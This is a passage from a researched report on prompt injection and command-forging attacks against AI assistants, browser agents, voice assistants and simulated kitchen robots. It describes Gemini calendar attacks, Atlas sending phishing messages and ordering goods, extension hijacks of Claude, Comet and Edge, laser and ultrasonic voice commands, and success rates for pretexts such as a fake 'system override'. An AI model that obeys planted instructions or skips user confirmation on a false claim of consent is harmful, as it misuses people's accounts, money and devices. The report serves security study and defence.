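With these in place, the researchers judged, an attacker would need an AI expert's skills, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The average of the six marks falls to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and no threat is rated above medium. But one more point on any mark would move the threats into the next band, where every threat with a severe or critical outcome is rated high.

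This step is a calculation about defences the researchers had proposed, and it depends on their estimate of how hard those would be to beat. It did not test Google's fixes, although the paper's abstract describes it as a reassessment "in response to deployed mitigations".

### Google's fixes and the attack that followed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June it called the techniques "theoretical", but said it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, to check its defences. It had extended confirmations to risky operations involving devices, other apps or a user's documents and mail. It had tightened its handling of suspicious web addresses and added classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to filter out malicious instructions.

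Requiring the user's confirmation is the most direct way to counter the delay. A user who says "thanks" doesn't know that her reply could turn on a boiler, but she would if she had to approve the action on her phone first. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that certain things should not be fully automated.

Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default settings that control who can add events to a user's calendar. They replied that some of the attacks had worked through an email subject or a document title instead. This answers the objection for the Zoom call, which they also set off by email, but not for the boiler, lights and windows, because the paper reports those attacks only through calendar invitations.

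Nassi and colleagues had warned that the next targets would be assistants that process incoming messages automatically, such as Apple's, which summarises notifications. One of the paper's three authors, Or Yair, later attacked Gemini through notifications. His employer, the security company SafeBreach (2026), published the results in June 2026. The planted text could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack or an ordinary text message, and Yair disguised it so that the command seemed to fit the conversation.

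The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack had familiar effects. It could make the voice assistant on Android open connected windows, put the phone into a Zoom call or present a fake message from the victim's boss. It could also alter Gemini's long-term memory, so the effect would last beyond the conversation. The victim didn't have to install a malicious app, and the attacker didn't need access to her calendar, so Wen's objection about calendar settings doesn't apply.

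Yair's attack is better evidence about Google's 2025 defences than the risk calculation is, because he got past them. The calculation assumed a different set of defences, so the attack doesn't refute it. The attack does show that a company can test the known attacks and their variations and still miss another way to reach the same boiler. Google has since patched this flaw too.

These attacks targeted only Gemini. Other home assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Apple's Siri, also read messages and control devices. Whether the same text would work on them depends on how their makers have separated those functions.

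### A browser agent sends messages and shops

A browser agent can operate any website where its user is logged in, including messaging and shopping sites. OpenAI released its Atlas browser, with a built-in ChatGPT agent, in October 2025. OpenAI explained in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser "just as you would". Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites.

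Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, attacked Atlas because they considered it the best protected browser of its kind. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks they published in August 2026. Both began with a comment under a post on X that linked to the attackers' website. The user asked Atlas to do something harmless, such as signing her up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. Atlas followed the link and read a page whose instructions presented further tasks as part of signing up.

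In the first attack, those tasks led Atlas to WhatsApp's website, where the user was logged in. It read her contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the message asked recipients to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread from one user to her contacts. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop the messages because they came from the user's real account.

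Atlas had several defences against this. Separate classifiers checked whether the page looked malicious, whether it contained injected instructions and whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site. The agent's standing instructions also required it to ask before sending a message. All of these defences relied on a model's judgement, and the researchers reworded and disguised their text until it got past all of them.

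Whether the user was asked to confirm also depended on the model, and the planted text contained a claim that she had already agreed. A confirmation protects the user only if software outside the model displays the question and waits for her own answer.

Atlas recognised WhatsApp as sensitive and showed a red ribbon on the screen while it sent the messages. A user who was watching could have intervened, but many people give a task to an agent so that they can do something else.

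The second attack led Atlas to Amazon, where it put a tablet in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the attackers'. A limit that OpenAI had written into the program stopped the agent from pressing the final "buy" button. Zenity Labs tried for a couple of days to get past this limit but failed.

The purchase still went through, because Amazon's website has its own AI assistant, Rufus, which can place an order when a customer asks. The researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, which ordered the contents of the basket on the victim's card, though it then described the tablet as an Xbox. They had not hijacked Rufus or given it any deceptive text. Rufus treated the request as the victim's because it came from her logged-in session.

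The limit on the button worked as OpenAI intended, and it was the only defence that rewording could not defeat. But it blocked only one way of placing an order, and the website had another. To protect the purchase, Amazon would have to require something the agent could not supply, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, however the order was placed.

### Other browsers and their makers' replies

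Atlas was one of five products in Zenity's research. Zenity (2026) had announced the first results in March under the name PleaseFix, with attacks on Perplexity's browser, Comet. In one attack, described in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the user asks the agent to accept a calendar invitation. Hidden text in the invitation sends the agent to a malicious site, where it is led to read files on the user's computer or take over her password manager.

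Perplexity had fixed the problem before the announcement, according to Channel Insider's *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers*. The fix blocked the agent from opening local files by their usual addresses, but Zenity got past it twice by writing the addresses differently. 1Password, which makes the password manager, said the cause was in the browser, not in its own product.

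Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, began with a malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox. Zenity used the agent's tool for running code inside an open page to copy the victim's mail, share her Google Drive and take over her Slack and X accounts. Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode in which Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

Attacks on Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge reached programs outside the browser that accept commands only from the same computer and trust whatever arrives that way. This gave Zenity's researchers control of the victim's machine on Comet and Gemini, and let them corrupt a database on Edge. Gemini and Edge had blocks meant to stop their agents from opening the local addresses of such programs, but Zenity says it quickly got around them.

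The makers disagreed about whether these were faults. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that some issued fixes while others said the agents were working as intended. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that Anthropic classified the report on Claude as "informative", and described both the Claude and Atlas attacks as unpatched.

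OpenAI received Zenity's report in January 2026 and acknowledged "meaningful risks" in February. By August, according to Gulf News, it said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to the browsing features of its newer ChatGPT app. This is more consistent with SecurityWeek's account than it seems, because OpenAI could make the attacks harder, but an agent whose job is to read pages and act on them has no single faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, within days of the presentation, but that doesn't settle whether the attacks also work on its successors.

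Zenity gains from alarm about browser agents, and CTech notes that the company announced $125 million in new funding the same week. Researchers at the University of Washington, who don't share that interest, found a related weakness. Some of the browser agents they studied mixed up information from different websites, probably because the agents compress their memory as they work. Franziska Roesner, whose work on camera buttons came up earlier, gave the example of a Reddit page containing an instruction to post the user's bank number on the agent's next visit. The agent might refuse at first but follow the instruction later, when it is in memory and no longer clearly linked to the page.

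The calendar attack on Gemini benefited from a similar delay between the assistant reading an instruction and acting on it. This delay also complicates Trail of Bits' proposal to list every origin whose content has entered the chat, because the list would have to cover the agent's stored memory and remain intact whenever the agent rewrites that memory.

Perplexity and OpenAI declined the university's report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky product in the study and could do the least.

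### How often the attacks work

A single success proves that a product lets a stranger's text reach a boiler or a camera, but it gives little indication of how often an attempt would succeed. To show the success rate, the researchers would have to report how many times they tried each attack and how many times it failed. Nassi and colleagues describe one successful chain for each effect, and Zenity shows the attacks in their final form, after many adjustments.

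Several things must go right for the attacker. In the calendar case, the invitation must be in the victim's calendar when she asks the assistant about her events, the model must follow the planted text, she must give a reply that sets off the action, and the device must be connected. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack step by step, notes that even a question about the calendar isn't guaranteed to activate the instructions.

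The attack could do harm even with a low success rate, because sending more invitations takes almost no money or effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of these five steps succeeded half the time, about three invitations in 100 would work, and an attacker who sent 10,000 to different homes would succeed in about 300 of them. An attacker targeting one person can't spread invitations across many homes, but can keep sending them until one works or the victim notices.

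Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws the paper described and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google can examine activity on its services that outsiders can't see, but Wen gave no figures. His statement is also more than a year old and predates the notification attack and Zenity's work on browsers.

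## Demonstrations in which another program gives the assistant its orders

A calendar invitation can turn on a boiler only if a language model follows instructions in text it was supposed to summarise. An attacker who forges a command doesn't have to rely on the model doing this, but does need a foothold on the victim's computer. In most of the demonstrations published in 2026, that foothold was a browser extension.

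### Extensions and built-in assistants

An extension is a small program that a user adds to her browser, for example to block advertisements or store passwords. She grants it permissions when she installs it, and two common ones were enough for several of the attacks below. One lets the extension change web pages. The other, called declarativeNetRequest, lets it block or alter the traffic between the browser and websites, which is how an ad blocker stops an advertisement from loading.

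Unit 42 describes browser extensions as ranking above web pages but below the browser itself. An extension can rewrite a page, but it can't give orders to another extension or take over the browser's privileged parts.

An assistant built into the browser needs some of the powers that extensions lack. It has to see the screen to answer questions about it, and it may need to open tabs, read files or listen to the user to carry out tasks. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that Forever Security, a company that has attacked five browser assistants, compares such an assistant to a "body" and a "brain". The body is the part inside the browser that can see and act, and the brain is the model on the assistant maker's servers.

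The part of the assistant that operates the device accepts commands from a trusted web page, such as Gemini's site in Chrome. This is risky because browser extensions exist largely to change web pages. An extension that can change the trusted page may be able to use it to send commands that the browser would block if the extension sent them directly.

### Chrome's Gemini panel

The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It arose because Chrome ran the same web app in ordinary tabs and in its side panel. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter Gemini's site in a tab, as they can any other site, and they gain no special powers by doing so. In the side panel, however, Chrome connects the app to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone.

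Extensions could also use declarativeNetRequest on the app in the panel, although Chrome should have stopped them from interfering with it. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* explains that the researchers weakened the app's protections and took over one of the scripts it loads. Chrome then carried out their commands as if Gemini had sent them.

In its report to Google, Unit 42 demonstrated an ordinary extension that started the camera and microphone without asking the user. The extension could also read files and folders on the computer and take screenshots of any site with HTTPS, the encrypted connection that nearly all websites now use.

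The planted code used the panel's functions directly, without asking Gemini to do anything, so the attack didn't depend on a language model making a mistake. Training Gemini to recognise malicious instructions would therefore not have protected the camera, and neither would a rule that Gemini must ask before using it. The check had to be in the browser, at the point where outside code could enter the panel.

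The attack worked only if the victim had the malicious extension installed and clicked the Gemini button to open the panel. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026, two months before the details became public. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells a browser that it advertises as protection against this kind of attack, but Google confirmed the flaw and paid a $7,000 reward for the report.

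### A scripted click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an extension, so the browser's ban on one extension commanding another should protect it. But it also takes instructions from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, which other extensions can change.

In late April 2026, the browser-security company LayerX reported that any browser extension, even one without special permissions, could give instructions to Claude for Chrome. Claude for Chrome checked that a message came from claude.ai, but not which script on the site had sent it. An attacker could therefore have Claude send emails, delete data or share documents as the user. Anthropic added a check, but according to SecurityWeek, LayerX found that an attacker could avoid it by switching Claude to another mode without the user's knowledge.

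As part of its response, Anthropic also stopped scripts on claude.ai from sending Claude arbitrary text and limited them to starting one of nine preset tasks. Three are practice exercises for new users. Three operate the delivery service DoorDash, the sales software Salesforce and the property site Zillow. The last three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document with its comments, and calendar.

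The Hacker News called the list a real improvement because it stopped attackers from choosing the words. However, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* noted that the patch did not change who could make requests.

Manifold Security, another security company, showed in July that an extension able to change claude.ai could still make Claude for Chrome start one of nine preset tasks. Claude for Chrome starts such a task when it detects a click on a particular button on the site. The extension can create that button, attach a task to it and click it with a script. The browser marks the click as untrusted because a script made it, but Claude for Chrome never checked the mark, TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of javascript* reports, citing the researcher Ax Sharma.

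That mark, the isTrusted flag, doesn't identify clicks made through the browser's automation interface, but it would have identified this one. Manifold proposes fixing the problem with one line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts.

The harm the forged click can do depends on a setting. By default, the panel opens with the task loaded, and the user must approve it before Claude reads anything. Manifold rates the flaw at 7.7 out of 10 in this mode. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task starts at once, and the rating rises to 9.6. Hexnode, a software company, notes that Anthropic has since renamed both modes. The default is safer, but the user sees a request to approve a normal task that Anthropic wrote, and its wording would not reveal that another extension had started it.

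The attack is more limited than the higher rating suggests. Manifold demonstrated the trigger, but The Hacker News describes no step that would send the attacker the contents of the user's mailbox. A task that changes something, such as a sales record in Salesforce, can still do damage without that step.

A forged click could also help an attacker who has planted instructions in an email. If his extension could start the Gmail task, he would not have to wait for the victim to ask about her mail. This is an inference, as Manifold did not test the two attacks together.

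Manifold also found a weakness in how Claude's panel decides whether to ask for approval. The panel reads this setting from its web address, so adding the right text to the address opens the panel in a mode that skips all permission checks. A red warning appears only after the session has started. At present, only Claude for Chrome can create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", saying the extension adds this text only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

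Anthropic had received both reports on 21 May. It closed the one about the forged click because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." It later marked an internal report on that problem as resolved. But Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one it had first examined. The Hacker News unpacked the same version, confirmed both weaknesses and found no patch as of 14 July.

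It is less clear whether Anthropic has since fixed the forged click. Forever Security reported a successful attack on the same extension in September, but that attack used a different method, so it doesn't show whether the forged click still works.

### BragJack

Forever Security published that attack as part of BragJack, a technique its researcher Gal Weizman used against five products: Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Chrome case is CVE-2026-0628, which Unit 42 had described. The Hacker News credits that flaw to Weizman too, so BragJack doesn't independently confirm it, though the other four cases are new.

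In each product, the extension inserted its code into a web page that the assistant trusted and issued commands from that page. Weizman calls this "prompt forcing" when the command is a prompt for the agent. Unlike in prompt injection, the agent receives the attacker's text as the user's request and carries it out with the powers it already has.

The missing check differed between products. In Comet, the agent accepted orders from several of Perplexity's web addresses, including one for testing. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) explains that this address had weaker protection than the main site. The test address normally redirected visitors to the main site, but the extension blocked the redirect and inserted its script into the test page.

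The extension gained control of Comet's agent and access to the browsing history, screenshots and any file on the computer. In the demonstration, the agent opened a test user's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address. Perplexity could have prevented this by not letting the public version of Comet take orders from a test site.

Microsoft divided Edge's assistant into two modes, Think and Do, and only Do can act. Weizman found a race condition, a flaw that occurs when two events happen in an unexpected order. If the extension supplied its prompt just as the assistant switched modes, the assistant accepted it and then regained the ability to act. According to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, the attack started from a marketing page that Microsoft had left accessible.

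Forever Security's results show large differences in what the five products exposed:

| Product | Camera and microphone | Files and screenshots | Control of the agent | CVE and severity | Confirmed fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | Version 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | No | Yes | Yes | None | None confirmed | $7,000 |
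| Edge | No | No | Yes | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | Version 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | No | No | Yes | None | None confirmed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | No | No | Yes | None | None confirmed | $600 |

Clubic's article on the bounties implies that all five companies fixed their flaws, but Xakep and The Hacker News give fixed versions only for Chrome and Edge. The Hacker News also notes that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that the makers accepted there was a problem but don't confirm every detail.

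Reports also differ on what the victim must do for the attack to work. The Hacker News writes that the extension needed a single click to reach each assistant, but reproduces a table in which none of the attacks requires a click. In Unit 42's earlier demonstration on Chrome, the user had to open Gemini.

A "no" in the camera column means that the extension couldn't switch the camera on directly. An attacker who controls the agent might still gain access to the camera by opening a video-calling site that already has the user's permission, depending on the agent's own limits and how the browser stores permissions. The published results don't include a test of this.

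### Forged messages inside browser agents

An attacker may not need an extension if he can take over the part of the browser that displays his web page. Browsers normally contain the damage through site isolation, which runs each website in a separate process, a program with its own memory and limited rights. An attacker who breaks into the process for his own page can't read the victim's mail in another tab. He needs a second, hard-to-find flaw to escape from the process.

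An agent can make that second flaw unnecessary. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source browsers with agents, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions that add an agent or assistant. Most of the nine have a similar structure. The user types her request into a panel, which sends it as an internal message to a background program, which passes it to the language model. The agent also has a small script in each web page that reads the page's content and can also send internal messages.

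The background programs checked what kind of message had arrived but not who had sent it. An attacker who controlled the process running his page could send a message that looked like a new request from the panel. The agent would then do for him whatever it could do for its user.

This attack worked on eight of the nine products. With Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, the attacker could open pages, click buttons and type text on other websites. It failed on WebPilot, which only summarises pages and has no tools useful for this attack. A second attack, which asked for the agent's stored data, obtained some private information from all nine products, including WebPilot's chat history and the key to its language-model account.

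Lee and colleagues used these powers in two longer demonstrations. In one, BrowserOS downloaded an unpublished paper from a test copy of a conference website and sent a summary of its abstract to the attackers. In the other, Nanobrowser read the victim's past conversations, wrote a phishing email that matched them and sent it from her Gmail account.

The forged requests could involve many steps. In the same study, instructions hidden in web pages failed whenever the task needed several actions, though they made BrowserOS open an address of the attacker's choosing in 89% of attempts, and Nanobrowser in 52%. Lee and colleagues give no comparable success rate for forged requests, so the results don't show how reliable those are. They do show that an attacker isn't held to the limits of prompt injection once the agent mistakes his requests for the user's.

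The attack has a precondition that is hard to meet. The attacker needs a bug in how the browser handles memory that lets him run code in the process for his page. The researchers used known bugs in an older version of Chromium, which would not have worked on an up-to-date browser. However, they found that Chrome had on average at least one published flaw of the necessary kind every two months between January 2023 and December 2025.

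The background program would stop the forged requests if it checked that each one came from the panel. The browser attaches the sender's origin to every internal message, and a compromised page can't change it. As with the scripted click in Claude for Chrome, the agent's developers didn't use information the browser already supplied.

Such a check is particularly important because some defences against planted text don't work here. Lee and colleagues also built a guard that compares each of the agent's actions with the user's original request. If an attacker forges that request, the actions the attacker wants will match it, so the guard will find no discrepancy.

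When the study appeared, BrowserOS was the only one of the nine whose makers had dealt with the reported flaws. But they had redesigned it so that requests now went to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues confirmed that a malicious web page could also send forged requests to this server, this time without exploiting a memory bug. The flaw Luz found in OpenClaw was similar.

### Cluely

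Cluely is a desktop assistant that monitors the screen and microphone to help its user in meetings and job interviews. It is hidden from screen sharing and the taskbar. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Hacktron found that a web page could use Cluely's access to the screen and microphone after a single click. Pedhapati described the flaw months later in *Turning Cluely into Malware*.

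Cluely is built with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs out of web pages. Clicking a link in one of the assistant's answers should open it in the user's browser. Cluely's developers had blocked links from loading inside one of its windows, but not inside the main one, where the answers appear, so clicking a link there replaced Cluely's interface with the linked page.

The page could then send commands to the rest of the program, because Cluely didn't check which page was in its main window or limit which commands that window could send. These commands could take a screenshot, record sound from the computer and turn on the microphone, among other things. In Hacktron's demonstration, the page took a screenshot and recorded ten seconds of audio as soon as it loaded. The operating system didn't block this because the user had already given Cluely access to the screen and the microphone.

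The attacker still had to get a link into one of Cluely's answers, and Pedhapati suggests using prompt injection to do this. For example, an interviewer could hide instructions in a task that made Cluely display a link that seemed to lead to the requirements. The model would only have to show the link, and the page behind it would start the recording.

Pedhapati also found that Cluely ran its window without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised program can reach. An attacker who also exploited a flaw in the browser engine could have taken over the whole computer, although Hacktron did not demonstrate this on Cluely. Hacktron did not check later versions, and Pedhapati notes that Cluely may have improved its security considerably since then.

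### The dispute over severity

The attacks on Chrome's Gemini panel, Claude and the three other BragJack products require the attacker to first get his extension into the victim's browser. As Clubic notes, he therefore can't attack just any internet user remotely. How serious these flaws are depends partly on how much weight this precondition deserves. Weizman had also seen no real attacks of this kind when he published his work.

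The ratings and rewards for these flaws vary. The flaw in Edge received a severity rating of only 4.2, and Opera and Anthropic paid Weizman less than $1,000 each. One can reasonably argue that such flaws are minor, because an extension with permission to change every page can already read an open mailbox and press "send". A malicious extension with that permission is a problem for the user whether or not her browser includes an assistant.

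Unit 42 argues that people underestimate attacks through extensions because they think of what an extension could do in an older browser. An ordinary extension can't switch on the camera or read the user's files, and a user who installs an ad blocker isn't agreeing to either. She may not have been careless in choosing it, either. Attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to people who already had them, and in *AiFrame* Zargarov found malicious extensions that Google's store had featured.

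A high rating is most justified when the assistant gives an extension a power it didn't have. By that measure, the Chrome flaw deserved its 8.8 rating from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Comet's exposure of local files was also serious, although it has no public rating. The forged click in Claude for Chrome is a less extreme case. It let an extension with permission to change only claude.ai start a task in the user's Gmail, which the extension had no permission to touch, but the attacker could choose only from nine tasks and, by default, needed the user's approval.

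Controlling an agent adds less for an extension that can already change every page. It mainly saves the attacker work, because he can describe a task in a sentence instead of writing code for each website. It may also make the attack harder to notice, because, as Xakep points out, the browser's legitimate assistant carries out the harmful actions and security software may find nothing suspicious.

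The severity scores are a poor way to compare these cases. Manifold gave 9.6 to a flaw that let an attacker start nine fixed tasks in one mode, while the Edge flaw, which let an attacker write his own prompt, received 4.2. Different organisations assigned the scores, using different assumptions about the user's settings and the difficulty of the attack. The bounties are no more consistent, although Clubic suggests that the makers paid more for flaws that exposed files or the camera than for those that exposed only an agent.

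The need for an installed extension is a real obstacle for a stranger trying to reach thousands of people, but much less of one for a spouse or a boss, two of the attackers Nassi and colleagues had in mind. They may have access to the victim's computer and could install the extension in a minute or two. The attacks on Cluely and the redesigned BrowserOS didn't need an extension at all. One click on a link was enough for Cluely, and with BrowserOS the victim only had to have a malicious page open.

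## Laboratory experiments on voice assistants and robots

A malicious extension forges orders from inside the user's computer. An attacker may be able to forge orders to a voice assistant from across the room, because the assistant treats speech that reaches its microphone as an order from its user. Researchers exploited this years before assistants ran on language models. Those older assistants waited for a wake word such as "Alexa", turned the speech that followed into text and matched it to commands their makers had predefined.

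### Ultrasound, lasers and a speaker that commands itself

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave voice commands to phones and speakers in sound too high for people to hear. These devices filter out everything above the audible range, but the microphone and its amplifier slightly distort the signal before it reaches the filter. If the incoming signal is *s*, the output is roughly *As + Bs²*, and the squared term creates new frequencies, including the differences between those in the input. When the researchers played a 20 kHz tone together with tones 2 kHz above and below it, a new 2 kHz tone appeared in the microphone's output. If a spoken command is shifted up into ultrasound, the distortion recreates it in the audible range in the same way, and it passes through the filter.

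The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models tested, with seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. It started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, which would let an attacker watch and listen, and tampered with the navigation in an Audi. The range depended mostly on the microphone. The attack worked from up to 165 cm away on an Amazon Echo and 175 cm on an iPhone 4s, but only within 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a parallel study, reported ranges of more than three metres for an Android phone and more than two for an Echo.

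Ultrasound weakens quickly in air, and a window blocks much of it. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues used light instead in *Light Commands* (2020), which they made public in November 2019. They aimed a laser at the microphone and varied its brightness in step with a recorded voice. The microphone responded as if to sound, partly because light creates a current in its chip and partly, they believe, because it makes the diaphragm vibrate.

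All 17 devices tested accepted commands sent by laser beam. A beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's worked on two smart speakers from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor available. The same power also worked on a Google Home from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window. Phones and tablets needed a stronger beam and a distance of 20 metres or less. The attacker always needed a clear line of sight to the microphone.

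Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Echo obeys commands played through its own speaker, so an attacker needs no special equipment. An attacker near the device could pair a phone with it over Bluetooth in about 25 seconds, without a PIN, and reconnect days later. A remote attacker had to get the user to open a radio "skill" (an Alexa app) that streamed the commands.

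An Echo normally turns its volume down when it hears the wake word, which makes the rest of a command played through its own speaker hard to recognise. A second flaw kept the volume up over Bluetooth and doubled the recognition rate on average. Esposito and colleagues combined the flaws and got the device to carry out commands correctly 99% of the time. They controlled appliances, bought unwanted items and altered calendars. In three volunteers' homes, the attack stayed unnoticed and kept working in most cases. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity.

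The same researchers could also make the Echo run a skill that posed as Alexa and listened to whatever the user said next. Amazon's rules limited silence in a skill's reply to ten seconds, but the software let a skill chain more than 400 such pauses. The skill could stay silent for over an hour, then ask the user for her PIN.

Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla, the lock maker August and a large microphone supplier about the laser attack before publishing. The companies couldn't replace the microphones in devices they had already sold, but software can look for signs that a command didn't come from a person in the room. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, describes a detector called EarArray that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound and caught 99% of inaudible commands in its tests. For lasers,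 Sugawara and colleagues suggest comparing the signals from a device's microphones, since sound reaches all of them and a narrow beam hits only one. They also note that a modified flashlight, whose beam covers the whole device, might defeat this check. The Echo's flaw looks easier to address, because the device has the information it needs to recognise a command it is playing itself.

### Whose voice counts

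A more general remedy would be for the assistant to accept commands only from its owner, but the smart speakers that Sugawara and colleagues tested didn't offer this. Google Home and Alexa speakers recognised voices mainly to personalise their answers. They blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices, presumably because they couldn't determine whose account to charge, but let those voices unlock doors.

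Phones checked who was speaking, but only for the wake word. The researchers trained phones to a woman's voice, then played the wake word in her voice and the command in a man's, and the phones carried it out. The researchers didn't need a recording of her, because for each of the four phones and tablets they found a close enough match among the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service.

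A spoken PIN also gave less protection than it appeared to. Alexa stopped after three wrong attempts, but Google Assistant left PIN checks to the makers of locks and cars. August didn't limit wrong guesses for its smart lock, and neither did Ford for its cars. Some functions needed no PIN, so an attacker who couldn't unlock the front door might still open the garage.

Google's and Apple's assistants have changed a lot since then, and voice cloning has made it easier to imitate a user's voice. Checking only the wake word, rather than the whole request, is a bigger weakness in an assistant built on a language model. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues mentioned at the start, planted speech reached the model while the agent was listening to its user. A voice check on the wake word wouldn't stop that attack, because the user says the wake word herself. The assistant would have to identify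 who spoke each later phrase, even when two voices overlap. It would then have to keep the stranger's words from influencing the answer, as it must with planted text.

With older assistants, an attacker had to say something close to a predefined command. Zhang and colleagues found that commands containing a phone number or web address were harder to get recognised than "turn on airplane mode", where a key word such as "airplane" could be enough. A language model lacks this protection because it can interpret a loosely worded request and choose the tools for it. However, Zhang, Sugawara and Esposito observed real products, while Liu and colleagues worked mostly in a sealed-off environment. The 99% figure from the Echo therefore can't be applied to a current assistant.

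### How a language model moves a robot

Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, divide the way a robot controlled by a language model carries out a request into stages. The language model, which serves as the planning module, receives the request and a description of the surroundings and breaks the task into steps. A translation module turns each step into function calls or motor commands. The hardware carries out the commands, and sensors send the result to the model so it can correct the plan.

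For instance, if a person asks a kitchen robot to cut an apple, the model might plan to find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it, and cut the apple. The translation module treats "cut" as an action and "apple" as its object. It has to work out where the apple is and how to move the arm, but not whether cutting the apple is a good idea.

This structure makes some attacks harder. An attacker only has to make a chatbot write the forbidden text, but a robot acts only if the model's output is a valid command for its hardware. Huang and colleagues report that tricks developed for chatbots often fail because the model invents functions the robot doesn't have. The structure also makes filtering harder. "Move forward" is harmless in an open room but dangerous beside a person, so a filter that checks only the words can't determine whether the command is safe.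 A model may also refuse a harmful request in words and still produce the commands that carry it out.

### False notices in a simulated kitchen

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi believe their August 2026 paper, *When Prompts Control Robots*, is the first systematic study of prompt injection in teams of robots. They simulated the robots in a virtual kitchen called AI2-THOR and controlled them with a research system called LLaMAR. In LLaMAR, one language model fills three roles for the whole team: a planner that divides up the task, an actor that chooses each robot's next move and a verifier that judges whether a step is complete. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, throughout.

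The robots had ordinary jobs, such as putting bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg, or to shut a knife in the microwave. The attacker's text could be added to the task itself, as if somebody had tampered with the queue of jobs, or it could appear among the things a robot had observed, like a notice on the kitchen counter. The attacker knew the robots' names and could see the room, but did not know how LLaMAR worded its prompts.

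For a single robot with the fridge task, the results depended on how the researchers framed the order to break the mug and egg:

| Framing of the false text | Success when added to the task | Success when added to the observations |
|---|---|---|
| A plain order | 50% | 20% |
| A claim to be a system override | 50% | 50% |
| A notice that the objects are contaminated | 60% | 70% |
| A warning that the fridge is leaking, so the food should go in the bin | 0% | 20% |
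| An order laid out like the robot's own commands | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is an average over five runs, and breaking one of the two objects counts as half. The model gave a plain order less weight when it came from the surroundings, so it distinguished a little between its task and what it saw. A plausible pretext mostly removed that distinction. The warning about the fridge rarely made the robot throw food away, but it stopped the robot from storing anything in all ten runs.

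The need for executable commands, the obstacle that Huang and colleagues describe, hardly hindered this attack. LLaMAR has a component that matches the model's free wording to the nearest command the simulator accepts, and it converted the attacker's requests as well as the user's. Almost every harmful action the model attempted was carried out.

Sabotage that took more steps succeeded less often. Putting the knife in the microwave required four steps in the right order. Across the three framings that the researchers tried on both goals, average success fell from 63% for the shorter goal to 15% for this one when the text was in the observations, but only from 57% to 45% when it was in the task. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the planner reads the task but not the observations. Later in the same paper, however, the planner picks up a false notice that appeared only in the observations.

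They class 44 of the 80 runs in this first phase as a "full hijack", meaning that the robot did what the attacker wanted and failed at its own task. But some of these must be runs in which the robot broke only one of two objects, because the override framing accounts for at least eight of the 44 and its average success was only 50%.

The sabotage could also be permanent. In another task, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. In 19 of 20 runs, it broke the mug before trying to put it away. Even if it then returned to the task, as it did in most runs after the contamination notice, it could put away only the plate and the bowl.

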